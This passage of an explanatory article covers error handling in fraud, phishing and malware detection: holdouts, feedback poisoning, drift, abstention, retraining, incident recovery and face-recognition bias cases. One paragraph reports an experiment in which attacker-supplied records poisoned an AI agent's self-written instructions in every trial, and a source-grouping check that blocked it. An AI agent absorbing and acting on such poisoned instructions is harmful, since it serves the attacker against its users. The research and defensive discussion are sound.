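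A thief may also try the same card ten times in a row, and those attempts aren't independent. Manapat's solution was to release or block the whole checkout session. Cardholders may need weeks to notice a charge, so he allowed about 60 days for disputes to arrive.

A risk team can set a budget for the fraud it deliberately lets through. Manapat gave $10,000 a month as an example. If the average fraud in the invented example cost $80, that budget would cover 125 frauds, or about 136 releases spread evenly over all scores. The interval would run from roughly 3% to 13%, which might be narrow enough to show that the filter is wrong less than half the time, but not to compare two good models.

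A holdout may harm people who don't benefit from it. A cardholder has to notice and dispute a fraudulent charge, and a shop may lose the goods. A company should release only small transactions and refund everyone affected. A holdout is unacceptable when one released item could do severe or lasting damage. No organisation should deliver a random sample of suspected ransomware to its staff, allow one in a hundred blocked logins to savings accounts, or ignore a few gun alerts as a test.

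In those cases, analysts can examine a random sample of blocked items without releasing them. They can open a suspicious file on an isolated test machine or phone the customer whose login failed. This lets no attacks through, but it relies on the analyst's judgement and takes working time. Deng's method uses such random audits to decide when a system may block or approve payments by itself. It calculates a cautious upper bound on the error rate from the audits, adds an allowance for the time since the audits, and permits automation only if the total stays below a set limit.

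For example, suppose a bank accepts up to 12% wrong blocks and assumes the error rate could rise by one percentage point a month. If the upper limit starts at 9.7%, as in the earlier example, it is 11.7% when the evidence is two months old, and automatic blocking can continue. At three months it is 12.7%, and the blocks have to go to analysts until fresher audits arrive.

Deng tested the method on three public datasets of card payments and cryptocurrency transactions, using simulated audits and assuming no change over time. The system could decide 67% to 84% of cases by itself, but analysts still had to look at 24% to 46% of all cases because they audited some of the automated decisions and handled the rest. Too few audits delayed the system's permission to act, while too many took up the time that automation was supposed to save.

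### When old verdicts train new models

Many security products learn from their users' decisions. Microsoft says that classifying alerts as true or false positives helps train Defender for Endpoint. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* says that its model takes in feedback when businesses mark payments as fraudulent. Such feedback helps the vendor correct mistakes that only the customer can recognise, but it also trains the model on customers' wrong verdicts. For example, a shop that marks a payment as fraud over a refund dispute teaches the model that a legitimate payment was fraudulent.

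A feedback loop arises when a system's own decisions shape the data it later learns from. If a model blocks most payments from one region, the company learns the outcomes of few payments there. Treating the blocked payments as proven fraud makes the next model rate the region as even riskier, while leaving them out gives it too few examples. Stripe left them out, and Manapat described how a model trained a year after the first one performed much worse, although it had the same design and amount of data. The first model had removed the clearest frauds from the data, and he thought that changes in fraudsters' behaviour couldn't explain such a large drop. Adding the randomly released payments to the training data, with their weights, makes the data reflect what would happen without any blocking.

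*Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that analyse company data, shows how misleading old decisions can be. One task concerns delivery couriers who steal orders. A risk engine had warned 659 couriers in the first half of the year and deactivated 203 of them, of whom 199 were thieves. But 254 of the 456 it didn't deactivate were thieves too. Using deactivation as the label for theft was therefore right about nearly all the deactivated couriers but wrong about more than half of the rest. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra trained several models on this history, and the result looked excellent when it checked them against the same kind of labels. The task's instructions had recommended those labels, and Astra's report included a warning that they weren't proof.

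The same thing can happen when people choose which cases to investigate. Insurers usually check the most suspicious claims, which finds a lot of fraud in the short term. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) argues that this can teach a model the wrong characteristics of fraud, because the model never learns from the claims that nobody checked. The paper recommends choosing claims at random, with a higher chance for those that look more suspicious. A claim with a 40% predicted chance of fraud would be four times as likely to be checked as one with 10%. The researchers acknowledge that comparing strategies on real data is difficult, because it requires a random sample of fully investigated claims.

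### When attackers send the feedback

An attacker can also give false feedback on purpose. They might report their own phishing messages as safe so that the filter learns to accept them, or report a competitor's newsletters as spam. Security teams have three main defences, and each has a drawback.

**Weighting sources** means giving more influence to people whose earlier reports proved right. Reports from the same organisation or network should also count together, so that 1,000 new accounts under one person's control don't outweigh ten experienced analysts. The drawback is that a newcomer with a genuine complaint has little influence.

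**Delaying use** of a report gives the vendor time to check it before a model learns from it. A two-week delay might give other users time to contradict a false report or an analyst time to examine the message. The delay also holds back valid corrections, so the affected customer needs a temporary exception.

**A fixed trusted set** is a collection of cases whose answers the vendor has verified and that feedback cannot change. Before releasing a retrained model, the vendor compares it with the old one on these cases and rejects the new model if it misses more attacks. The vendor has to add new cases as attacks change. The test can still miss an attacker who wants to get a single web address accepted, because this may not visibly affect the results on 10,000 test messages, so the vendor should also check which individual verdicts have changed.

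Research on AI agents that learn from experience suggests how well such checks can work. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment called PoisonedEvolution, in which an agent wrote reusable instructions for itself based on 30 records of earlier tasks, three of them supplied by an attacker. In one setting, the attacker's content ended up in the agent's instructions in all 25 trials. A check that rejected instructions supported by only one group of sources reduced this to none.

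This is a striking result for an attacker who controlled only a tenth of the data, but it is limited evidence of how the defence would perform in practice. The experimenters assumed that the check would already have information on which records belonged together, and they tested it on only a few harmless cases. As Chen and colleagues point out, attackers working together could also pretend to be independent. A spam filter also differs from an agent in many ways, so the figures can't be applied to email reports.

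### Removing a wrong label and everything it has affected

By the time somebody discovers a wrong label, other parts of the system may have copied it or learned from it. Suppose an analyst marks a supplier's payment page as phishing, and a colleague corrects the entry a month later. Parts of the system that used the old label may still block the supplier's invoices.

| Where the wrong label went | What has to happen |
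|---|---|
| An engineer wrote a blocking rule based on it | Narrow or remove the rule |
| An AI assistant included it in a summary for later shifts | Correct the summary and recheck decisions that relied on it |
| Version 14 of the phishing model trained on it | Restore version 13, or retrain without the label |
| Version 14's verdicts became labels for version 15 | Recheck its verdicts on similar pages |
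| The company sent it to partners on a shared block list | Send a correction and ask whether they have applied it |

Chen and colleagues call such copies and consequences "descendants". They argue that an organisation should judge a repair by how many descendants it has dealt with. Correcting the original entry in the example would fix one of six items. If the wrong label came from an attacker who had marked a phishing site as safe, the other five could keep letting attacks through after the security team believed it had fixed the problem.

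They recommend isolating the faulty item and recording what came from it before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy the evidence needed to find other affected items. The team should then correct each descendant and test whether the original problem comes back, including after the system resumes learning. Its final report should list what it checked, what it could not reach and what still matched the wrong label. In the supplier's case, the partners' block lists might be out of reach, and the team should report that instead of declaring the problem solved.

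All of this depends on records the company must keep from the start. Each label needs an identifier, a source and a date, and each rule, summary and model version needs a list of the labels behind it. Without these records, the team can search for the payment page's address and find copies of it, but that search won't find a general rule, such as "block payment pages on new domains", that somebody wrote because of that page's label.

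Few existing tools cover the whole process. Chen and colleagues reviewed 683 papers and found much more work on keeping bad information out or blocking its immediate effects than on repairing what it had already influenced. One system they describe, SafeEvolve, stops using an agent's instructions after they have led to too many unsafe results. In the reported tests, the agent never retrieved those instructions again, but the tests didn't cover everything that might have been derived from them.

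How far the team traces a wrong label should depend on how much influence the label could have had. One wrong label among a million training examples will probably change the model very little, so retraining just to remove it would rarely be worthwhile. The team can check the label's effect by running the supplier's old messages through the model. A single label that became a rule can block every invoice the supplier sends, so rules and shared lists are usually the best place to start.

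## How should organisations plan for drift and unfamiliar attacks?

A detection system can get worse even if nobody changes it and all its training labels are correct, because the programs and messages it checks now differ from those its model learned from. This problem, called drift, makes recovery harder because engineers have no faulty update to withdraw.

### What changes, and why it changes quickly

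Sometimes the inputs change but what counts as malicious does not. After an Android update, for example, developers start using new operating system functions, and their harmless apps stop resembling the ones the model was trained on. The model may then flag an ordinary torch app because that combination of functions was not in its training data.

At other times the inputs look the same but mean something else. Links to a document-signing service may be a sign of honest business for years, until criminals start sending their own documents through it. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) describes a harder case, in which the measured features of a new malware family are indistinguishable from those of harmless apps. Retraining on the same features can't separate the two, so the model needs a new measurement, such as what the app does while it runs.

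The share of emails that are attacks can also change. If phishing halves after police arrest a gang, this base rate falls, and so does the filter's precision.

These changes often happen together, and Barbero and colleagues note that it can be extremely difficult to tell how much error each causes. Security researchers therefore tend to call them all "concept drift". The differences between them still matter when reading test results. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification* (2025) covers only shifts in which the meaning stays the same, so a model that did well in its tests could still fail when criminals adopt a trusted service.

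Malware developers deliberately try to fool detectors, whereas in most fields the data don't react to the model. A forecast of electricity demand, for example, becomes less accurate as households buy heat pumps, but they buy them for unrelated reasons. According to research cited in *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, which runs files through about 70 antivirus products. They then revise the code until no product flags it, so the malware is already unfamiliar to the detectors on the day of its release.

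Harmless software changes too. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) compared Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and found that harmless apps had changed more since 2013 than malware had. Barbero and colleagues, who studied apps from 2014 to 2018, blamed the loss of accuracy mostly on changes in malware. Both findings can be right, because a harmless app can change a lot without starting to look malicious, while a small, deliberate change may be enough to hide malware.

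### Noticing drift before the true labels arrive

The most direct way to tell whether a model is failing is to count its mistakes, but this requires true labels. These usually arrive late for malware, as *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out. For *EMBER2024*, a public collection of 3.2 million files for testing detectors, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) rechecked each file's antivirus verdicts at least 90 days after the file first appeared. A security team can't wait that long to learn that its model is failing, so it has to rely on indirect signs.

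Input statistics show whether this month's files or messages resemble the training data. Kamol and colleagues used a measure that is 0 when two sets of values have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap. The average rose from 0.0006 in 2013 to 0.14 in 2025 for features describing how the parts of an app's code call each other.

However, the amount that features changed was a poor guide to how much a detector's performance fell. Features read from an app's files without running it were the most stable, yet a detector using only those features declined almost as much as one using the code-call features. F1 combines precision with the share of malware caught, and is high only when both are. It fell from about 92% on apps from 2014 to 36% on apps from 2018 to 2025 for the first detector, and to 30% for the second. Input statistics can also entirely miss a change in what the inputs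 mean, because the inputs may look the same as before.

**Score distributions** show how confident the model is. If more scores than usual fall near the threshold, the model is probably receiving unfamiliar cases. This check misses attacks that the model classifies as harmless with high confidence. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) tested CADE, which treats an app as familiar if it lies close to the centre of a known group. Among the 1% of apps that CADE rated most familiar, about 17% of the verdicts were wrong, compared with a typical error rate of 8% in the study.

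Disagreement between models can reveal drift when the models look at different evidence. Kamol and colleagues trained three detectors on apps from 2013, one using the apps' files, one their behaviour and one their code calls. On a scale where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the detectors' agreement was 0.77 in 2014 and below zero in 2024. But disagreement doesn't show which detector is wrong, and the detectors won't disagree about an attack that fools all three.

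Override and appeal rates are easy to collect, but they mostly reflect false positives. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on more than a million Android apps. The study trained them on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back one month of each year for testing, then tested them on apps from later years without updating them. The table shows the results for the best detector in the first test period.

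| Apps tested | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

If complaints tracked false positives, they would have halved while the detector went from missing one malicious app in 57 to missing nearly two in three. A team that monitored only appeals would have concluded that the model was improving. False positives can also rise as a detector ages. On an older dataset, API Graph, the same type of detector went from flagging 0.3% of harmless apps to flagging 0.6%. The results varied widely from year to year, and no vendor would leave a 2014 model unchanged until 2025, so the table shows the direction of the problem better than its usual size.

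A delayed check can give a partial measure of what the filter misses. Each week, the team can look back at the messages from a month ago that it now knows were phishing and calculate what share the filter delivered. If it knows of 1,000 and the filter delivered 30, the late-detection share is 3%. The true share of phishing delivered is probably higher, because the team still doesn't know about some attacks. A random audit of delivered mail would work less well. If one delivered message in 10,000 is phishing, checking 1,000 of them will usually find none.

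### Letting the model decline to decide

Abstention means the model makes no decision and passes the case to a person or another method. A simple version refers every case with a score near the threshold. Conformal methods instead measure how unusual a case is compared with a calibration set of earlier examples with known labels.

Suppose an email filter judges a message to be harmless. The filter needs a measure of strangeness, such as how close the message lies to the model's dividing line between harmless and malicious. It calculates this for the new message and for 999 known harmless messages that it did not train on. The conformal p-value is

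*p* = (1 + number of calibration examples at least as strange as the new one) / (1 + total number of calibration examples)

If four of the 999 messages are at least as strange as the new one, *p* = (1 + 4) / (1 + 999) = 0.005. That is below a cut-off of 1%, so the new message goes to a person. If 300 were at least as strange, *p* would be 0.301 and the filter would deliver the message. Barbero and colleagues use the plain proportion, which in the first example would be 4/999, or 0.004. Adding one to both numbers counts the new message as part of the group, so *p* can never be zero.

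The method guarantees that the filter will refer about 1% of ordinary harmless messages. If a new message comes from the same source as the other 999, it is equally likely to hold any place when all 1,000 are ranked by strangeness. It falls at or below the 1% cut-off only if it is one of the ten strangest, a 10 in 1,000 chance. The guarantee doesn't mean that 99% of the verdicts the filter keeps are correct.

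Drift breaks the guarantee because new messages no longer come from the same source as the calibration set. Suppose a tenth of the company's mail is now a new type of invoice, and nearly all of these have *p* below 1%. The filter will refer about 11% of its mail instead of 1%. This increase is a useful warning, and Barbero and colleagues use low values of *p* as evidence that a case differs from past ones.

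The method gives no warning if an attack looks ordinary. If strangeness is measured as closeness to the line between harmless and malicious, a phishing message far on the harmless side gets a high p-value and is let through. The choice of strangeness measure therefore matters more than the formula. For example, a model made of many decision trees could use the share of trees that disagree with the verdict.

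The organisation also has to decide what happens to a case while it waits for review. Reviewers have limited time, and although holding a suspicious program for a day may be fine, holding every unfamiliar invoice may not be. Barbero and colleagues suggest milder checks for uncertain cases. For example, a website could ask the owner of a possibly fake account to solve a simple puzzle at the next login, and demand proof of identity only when the model is confident that the account is fake.

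### How well these methods have held up

Transcend, a system by Jordaney and colleagues, applied conformal methods to ageing malware detectors. It was very slow because it had to retrain the detector once for every training example. The team also simulated drift by combining two different collections of apps, which probably made the new apps easier to recognise.

*TESSERACT* (2018) addressed a wider problem in how researchers tested malware detectors. Many had split old and new apps at random between training and testing, so their models could learn from apps newer than the ones they were tested on. *TESSERACT* required researchers to train on older apps, test on newer ones and use a realistic share of malware, which it put at about 10% for Android.

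Barbero and colleagues followed those rules when they built Transcendent, a faster successor to Transcend. They trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years, using about 259,000 apps in total. Without abstention, the detector became worse than random guessing in less than a year. With abstention, two of the three versions kept F1 above 80% for two years on the cases they accepted. Every verdict those two versions referred would have been wrong. The system referred about 26 apps a day, while an average company could label 80 a day by one estimate.

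CADE, which followed in 2021, finds the apps furthest from any known group and sends them to people to label. The detector then retrains on the labelled apps.

More recent tests are less encouraging. Herzog and colleagues compared 16 confidence scores, including CADE's and four versions of Transcendent, from July 2022 to December 2024. The detectors started with about 68,000 labelled apps from 2021 and received 400 new labels a month. Even so, every detector lost between 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points of F1 a month, or roughly 10 to 19 a year. The best had an average F1 of only 43.5%.

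Abstention helped some detectors and harmed others. Each was supposed to refer about 400 apps a month to reviewers. For nine of the 16 uncertainty scores, F1 was lower on the remaining apps than on the full set, because the detector had referred too many correct detections. The four versions of Transcendent raised F1 by six to seven points, but Cavallaro, who helped create Transcendent, also co-wrote this comparison. For every score, the 400 most uncertain apps included at most 31% of a month's mistakes. A random choice would have found about 12%, so abstention helps reviewers find mistakes, but most mistakes never reach them.

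The same comparison shows why a team should test abstention on its own data. On three older collections, the detectors the researchers retested declined only slightly or improved. With identical CADE predictions, one score raised F1 by four points and another lowered it by about 35.

Kamol and colleagues found a similar decline over a longer period. They tested two methods on 858,859 apps, with up to 400 new labels a month. With features from the apps' files, the better method's F1 fell from 96% in 2014 to 71% in 2018–2025, while the other method, CADE, fell from 92% to 21%. Their collection contains more malware than most real app stores, so these percentages don't predict results in any particular store. Still, both studies suggest that a few hundred new labels a month can slow the decline but not stop it.

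### How often should a model be retrained?

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared three policies: never retraining, retraining on every batch of 50 samples, and retraining only when a drift detector reports a change. The comparison used 23,190 malicious Android apps dated from 2005 to 2020. The table gives the average results for one type of model, a small neural network, with one of the drift detectors.

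| Policy | Accuracy | Models trained |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 82.5% | One |
| Retrain when the detector reports drift | 94.8% | Over 58% fewer than with constant retraining |
| Retrain on every batch | 96.7% | One per batch |

Waiting for a drift signal to retrain lowered accuracy by about two percentage points and avoided more than half of the training. But the experiment was easier than real malware detection. The models only had to tell one malware family from another, not malware from harmless apps. The researchers also tuned the models on the test samples, which they acknowledge gives a best-case result. Each new model also had correct labels from the same batch it was tested on.

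In practice, labels are the main obstacle to frequent retraining. A team that retrains every day has to use labels that are only hours old. Some malicious files will still be labelled harmless because no antivirus product has recognised them yet, and training on those labels teaches the model to keep missing those files.

Problems can be worse when a model produces its own training labels. Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, a detector that updates itself using its own predictions. It stayed fairly stable for most of a two-year test but deteriorated in the last four months, as it learned from more and more of its own mistakes. Attackers can also plant false feedback, and frequent updates leave less time to find it.

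Every new model also makes some new mistakes. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) describes "security regression", in which malware that the old model caught gets past the new one. This can happen even when overall accuracy improves. If a new model catches 300 attacks that the old one missed and misses 40 that the old one caught, it catches 260 more in total, but criminals can use those 40 again. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) likewise found that detectors may not stay consistent over time even with retraining.

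Most organisations can reasonably retrain on a schedule that matches how fast reliable labels arrive, and earlier when several signs point to drift. The model also needs a maximum age, because a drift signal may miss a change in what the data means. When an attack is already spreading, writing a rule by hand is usually faster than retraining.

### Recovering from an attack the system missed

An unfamiliar attack that gets through is a false negative, and improving the model afterwards doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged at first. When VirusTotal scanned the files again at least 30 days later, at least five unrelated products flagged each one.

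The detector released with EMBER2024 catches 94.5% of malware in the ordinary test set while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless files, according to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026). It does substantially worse on the 6,315 files. The number doesn't show how common such attacks are. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file as harmless if no product flagged it in the later scan, so their harmless files could include malware that stayed hidden longer.

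To look back, an organisation needs data from before it knew what to look for. Suppose criminals take over a supplier's mailbox and send 60 employees a link to a fake login page on 2 March. The filter delivers every message because the sender is familiar. On 20 March the vendor releases a detection for the page. If the company keeps its email and web logs for only 14 days, it can no longer see who visited the page. In the Mandiant investigations described earlier, the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, so 14 days of logs would miss the start of about half the intrusions. Storing every message for a year may be too expensive or intrusive, but links, sender addresses and file fingerprints take little space.

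The company then runs the new detection over its stored data, which can cause new mistakes. If a rule wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless messages, it will flag about 5,000 of them in a store of 50 million. Someone should check a sample of the flagged messages before the system removes any, and the system should quarantine them instead of deleting them. The search has to include forwarded copies and other mailboxes.

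Removing the message doesn't undo what people did after reading it. Suppose the logs show that nine employees opened the link and three typed in their passwords. The team should reset those passwords and end all active sessions, because an intruder may stay logged in after a password change. It should also look for changes that would let the intruder return or keep reading mail, such as a rule that forwards messages to an outside address.

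Next, the team traces what the three accounts have done since 2 March, including the files they opened, the computers they reached and the messages they sent. If one account sent the link to 25 more people, the team has to repeat the search for all of them. It should also tell the supplier, whose mailbox the criminals may still control, and suspend any allow-list entry for that address.

### When an older model or a simple rule is the better fallback

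A rollback can make the system miss newer attacks again, because the earlier model was trained before they appeared. In the example of the 300 and 40 attacks, rolling back would restore 40 detections and lose 300.

Before restoring an old model, engineers should run it on attacks from the past few weeks. If it misses an important group of these attacks, they can add temporary hand-written rules for that group. Once a corrected model is ready, they should use it to re-scan everything that arrived during the rollback, since some attacks may have got through.

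Restoring an older model makes little sense when drift is the problem, because that model is even more out of date. Simple rules may work better in that case. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* notes that signatures, which match known malware exactly, give stable results but fail after slight changes to a file. They are a sensible fallback against attacks the team already knows, but not against new ones.

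Other rules don't depend on recognising the attack. A payroll server that runs the same 12 programs all year can refuse every other program. A finance department can confirm each change of bank details by phone, even if the email requesting it looks perfect. Such rules work best when normal activity is limited and predictable. On a software developer's laptop, a list of 12 permitted programs would block ordinary work every day.

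A team should fall back on rules when recent checks show that the model performs no better than the rules, or when it refers more cases than reviewers can handle. The team has to write and test the rules beforehand, because writing them during an attack takes time and makes mistakes more likely.

### A plan for one email filter

Suppose a company receives 100,000 messages a day. At a 1% cut-off, the filter would refer about 1,000 of them even without drift. Checking them all at a minute each would take about 17 hours, so people check only the referred messages that ask for money or a password, about 100 a day. The company delivers the other referred messages with a warning. These numbers are invented, and a real company would set its own from past data.

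| Part of the plan | What the company decides in advance |
|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 3% of messages fall below the 1% cut-off for two days, or the late-detection share exceeds 5% |
| Interim setting | The filter holds all messages that ask for a password or a change of bank details until a person or a phone call confirms them; hand-written rules for known attacks stay on |
| Owner | A named engineer, with a deputy at night, who can change the setting without a meeting |
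| Retraining data | Verified messages from the past year, recent missed attacks and a random sample of ordinary mail; no unchecked verdicts from the old model |
| Return criterion | For seven days, the new model catches at least 95% of recent verified phishing and flags no more than 0.1% of harmless mail |

The first trigger reacts within days but can miss attacks that look ordinary. The second can catch those attacks, but only weeks later. When either fires, the engineer should first look for a harmless explanation, such as a new invoicing system or a broken data feed.

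The interim setting applies to all messages with those requests, including ones the model classifies as ordinary, because the company no longer trusts the model's confidence. If 400 messages a day contain a request for a password or a change of bank details, checking them takes nearly seven hours at a minute each, and longer if staff have to phone. The company has to know in advance who will do this work. It may also have to tell suppliers to expect calls.

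The new model should run alongside the old one during the seven days, scoring live mail without acting on it. The test messages must be more recent than the training data, or the result will look too good. There must also be enough of them, because with only 20 phishing messages, one miss uses up the whole 5% allowance. The engineer should look at each attack the old model caught and the new one missed, and add a rule for any that criminals are still using.

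The interim setting also needs a time limit, say 30 days. If no model has met the return criterion by then, the owner has to decide whether to buy a different filter, keep the manual checks or accept a higher risk. Without a limit, the company could go on holding its suppliers' messages for months.

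## What can be done about errors caused by biased training data?

People call training data biased when it comes from a different setting from the one where the model is used. Such data can cause errors from the model's first day, whereas drift causes them later, as good data goes out of date. For example, a phishing filter trained on English business email may quarantine ordinary Polish invoices because its training data included so few of them. People also call a system biased when it makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others, such as face-recognition software that wrongly matches Black women more often than white men.

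Unrepresentative data often causes unequal error rates, but each can occur without the other. A malware detector trained on an unrepresentative set of apps can make many mistakes without disadvantaging any ethnic group. If a retailer installs a face-recognition model only in Black neighbourhoods, most of the people it wrongly flags will be Black, even if the model is equally accurate for all ethnic groups. Better training data would not fix this disparity, because it results from where the retailer put the cameras.

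### How security data becomes unrepresentative

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp and colleagues, 2020) described ten common mistakes in security research that uses machine learning, and found them even in papers at top conferences. One is sampling bias, where the examples do not represent the data the system will meet in use. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends the list to researchers, but does not count how many recent papers make the same mistakes. Some of the newer malware studies described earlier avoid one kind of unrealistic test by training on older apps and testing on later ones, but this is too little evidence to show that practice has improved generally.

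In malware research, bias can come from where the apps were collected. If a team takes its harmless apps from Google's store and its malicious ones from a smaller store, the model can score well by learning to recognise the smaller store, for example from an advertising component that most of that store's apps contain. The model will then flag harmless apps from that store at any company whose staff use it.

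Phishing collections often rely on messages that users reported, so they contain few of the attacks that fooled everyone. Fraud data lacks the outcomes of blocked payments, as described earlier. A shop that expands into a new country has almost no local payments to train its filter on, so the filter may treat a common local habit, such as paying with prepaid cards, as a sign of fraud.

Engineers can look for these problems by running the model on a few weeks of local traffic without letting it act, and counting false positives separately for each language, office or type of customer. A low overall rate can hide a high one for a small group, as it did for the security workers in the misuse-classifier example.

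### The Rite Aid case

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops from October 2012 to July 2020, according to a summary by NCJA, a criminal-justice association. The software compared customers with a watch list of people the company suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. Rite Aid trained its security workers to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to tens of thousands of people. Many of the pictures were of poor quality. Progressive Grocer reports that they came from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories.

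In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Rite Aid of failing to protect customers from the mistakes of its system, which had produced thousands of false matches. According to State AG Report's summary of the complaint, employees who received an alert banned misidentified customers from shops, publicly accused them of past crimes, and detained or searched them. Rite Aid had also told employees not to reveal the system to customers, according to Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*, so an innocent shopper had little chance of learning what had gone wrong.

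Rite Aid's face recognition system was more likely to produce false matches in shops in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where white people were. Rite Aid had also put more of the cameras in those areas. According to the complaint, quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, about 80% of all Rite Aid shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were in other areas. By those figures, a shop in one of the other areas was about six times as likely to have the system, so its customers would have suffered more false matches even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone.

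One photograph shows how little checking took place. Staff in the Bronx, New York, added it to the watch list in May 2020, and it set off more than 1,000 alerts over the next several months. FTC staff wrote that 99% of these came from the Los Angeles area. The photograph accounted for nearly 5% of all the system's alerts in that period, so a weekly list of the pictures matched most often would have exposed it.

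The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had no procedure for tracking false matches. The company later switched to a technology that let employees report a "bad match". It required them to do so but did not make sure that they did. In a passage reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the FTC concluded that Rite Aid had no reasonable basis for believing that any given alert was likely to be accurate.

These allegations don't establish that the model's training data was biased. Poor pictures, the choice of shops and the lack of testing could explain much of the harm, and retraining the model wouldn't have fixed any of them.

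The FTC's 2023 order settled the charges of unfair practices against Rite Aid without a trial. The company agreed to stop using face recognition for five years, and to set up a monitoring programme if it wants to use such systems for certain purposes afterwards, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*.

### What the British police tests found

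British police use face recognition to search about 19 million photographs of people taken at police stations. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, for example from a security camera, and the software lists the most similar faces. Police make around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software, which comes from Cognitec. The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and a database of about 180,000 police photographs divided evenly among six groups. In 3,914 searches, the volunteer's own photograph was not in the database, so any match the software returned was false. The table shows how often that happened. A higher threshold requires a closer resemblance.

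| Person searched for | Threshold 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| *True matches found, all groups* | *99.8%* | *99.0%* | *97.4%* | *91.9%* |

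At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman was about 100 times as likely to return a false match as a search for a white woman. The false match rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%). At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software found only 87% of the Black volunteers who were in the database, compared with 98% of the Asian volunteers.

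A false match harms someone whose photograph is in the database, usually a person from the same group as the one police are looking for. The total harm to each group therefore depends partly on whom police search for. The laboratory calculated that if searches followed the pattern of arrests, white men would make up 29% of the people wrongly ranked first at a threshold of 0.70, and Black women 9%. It pointed out that the mix of searches can matter more than the software's bias. But white men account for about 69% of those arrests and Black women about 1%, so Black women would still be wrongly ranked first far more often than their share of searches would suggest.

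These rates don't show how often police get false matches in practice. The test pictures were mostly good, while many security-camera pictures are poor. The real database is also about 100 times larger, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike.

The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers cameras that compare passers-by with a watch list. With 18,000 faces on the list and a threshold of 55, the expected rate is one false alert for every 5,700 people. At a threshold of 50, it is one in 1,900 overall but about one in 375 for Black women, which exceeds the police guideline of fewer than one in 1,000. Cutting the list to 1,800 faces would bring the rate for Black women within the guideline, because the false alert rate falls roughly in proportion to the length of the list.

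The laboratory calls this software equitable at a setting of 55 because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. That is weak evidence of equality, since only three volunteers had a false alert at that setting. If none of *n* randomly chosen people has an error, the true share could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The test included 60 Black women, so even if none of them had an error, the true rate for Black women could be as high as about 5%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would require testing about 3,000 Black women without an error.

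Figures from actual use have the same limitation. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25. Ten of these were false, which is too few to compare six groups.

### A threshold that went up and came down again

Police chiefs learned about the Cognitec software's bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the results. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which significantly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change within weeks.

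At 25,000 searches a month, the change would have cut the number that produced a lead from 14,000 to 3,500. Police have not published how many of the 10,500 missing leads pointed to the right person, so it is unclear how serious the loss was. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about seven percentage points of true matches, so many of the missing leads may have been false. However, a poor picture can lower the score of a true match, so police may have lost a larger share of true matches than were lost in the laboratory.

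The Home Office relies on people to catch the software's mistakes. It says a trained user and an investigating officer must look at every potential match, and that they always seek other evidence before acting. In 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, found that this didn't always happen. According to its *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, some less experienced investigators did not understand they had to corroborate a match. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that in a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action.

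Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that the inspectorate could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match. The absence of reported wrongful arrests is also less reassuring because 22 forces sent in either no audit return or an incomplete one, according to LBC.

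The data protection regulator, the ICO, had not known about the problem either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner said it was disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier, even though it was in regular contact with the Home Office and police.

### Why a rollback seldom helps

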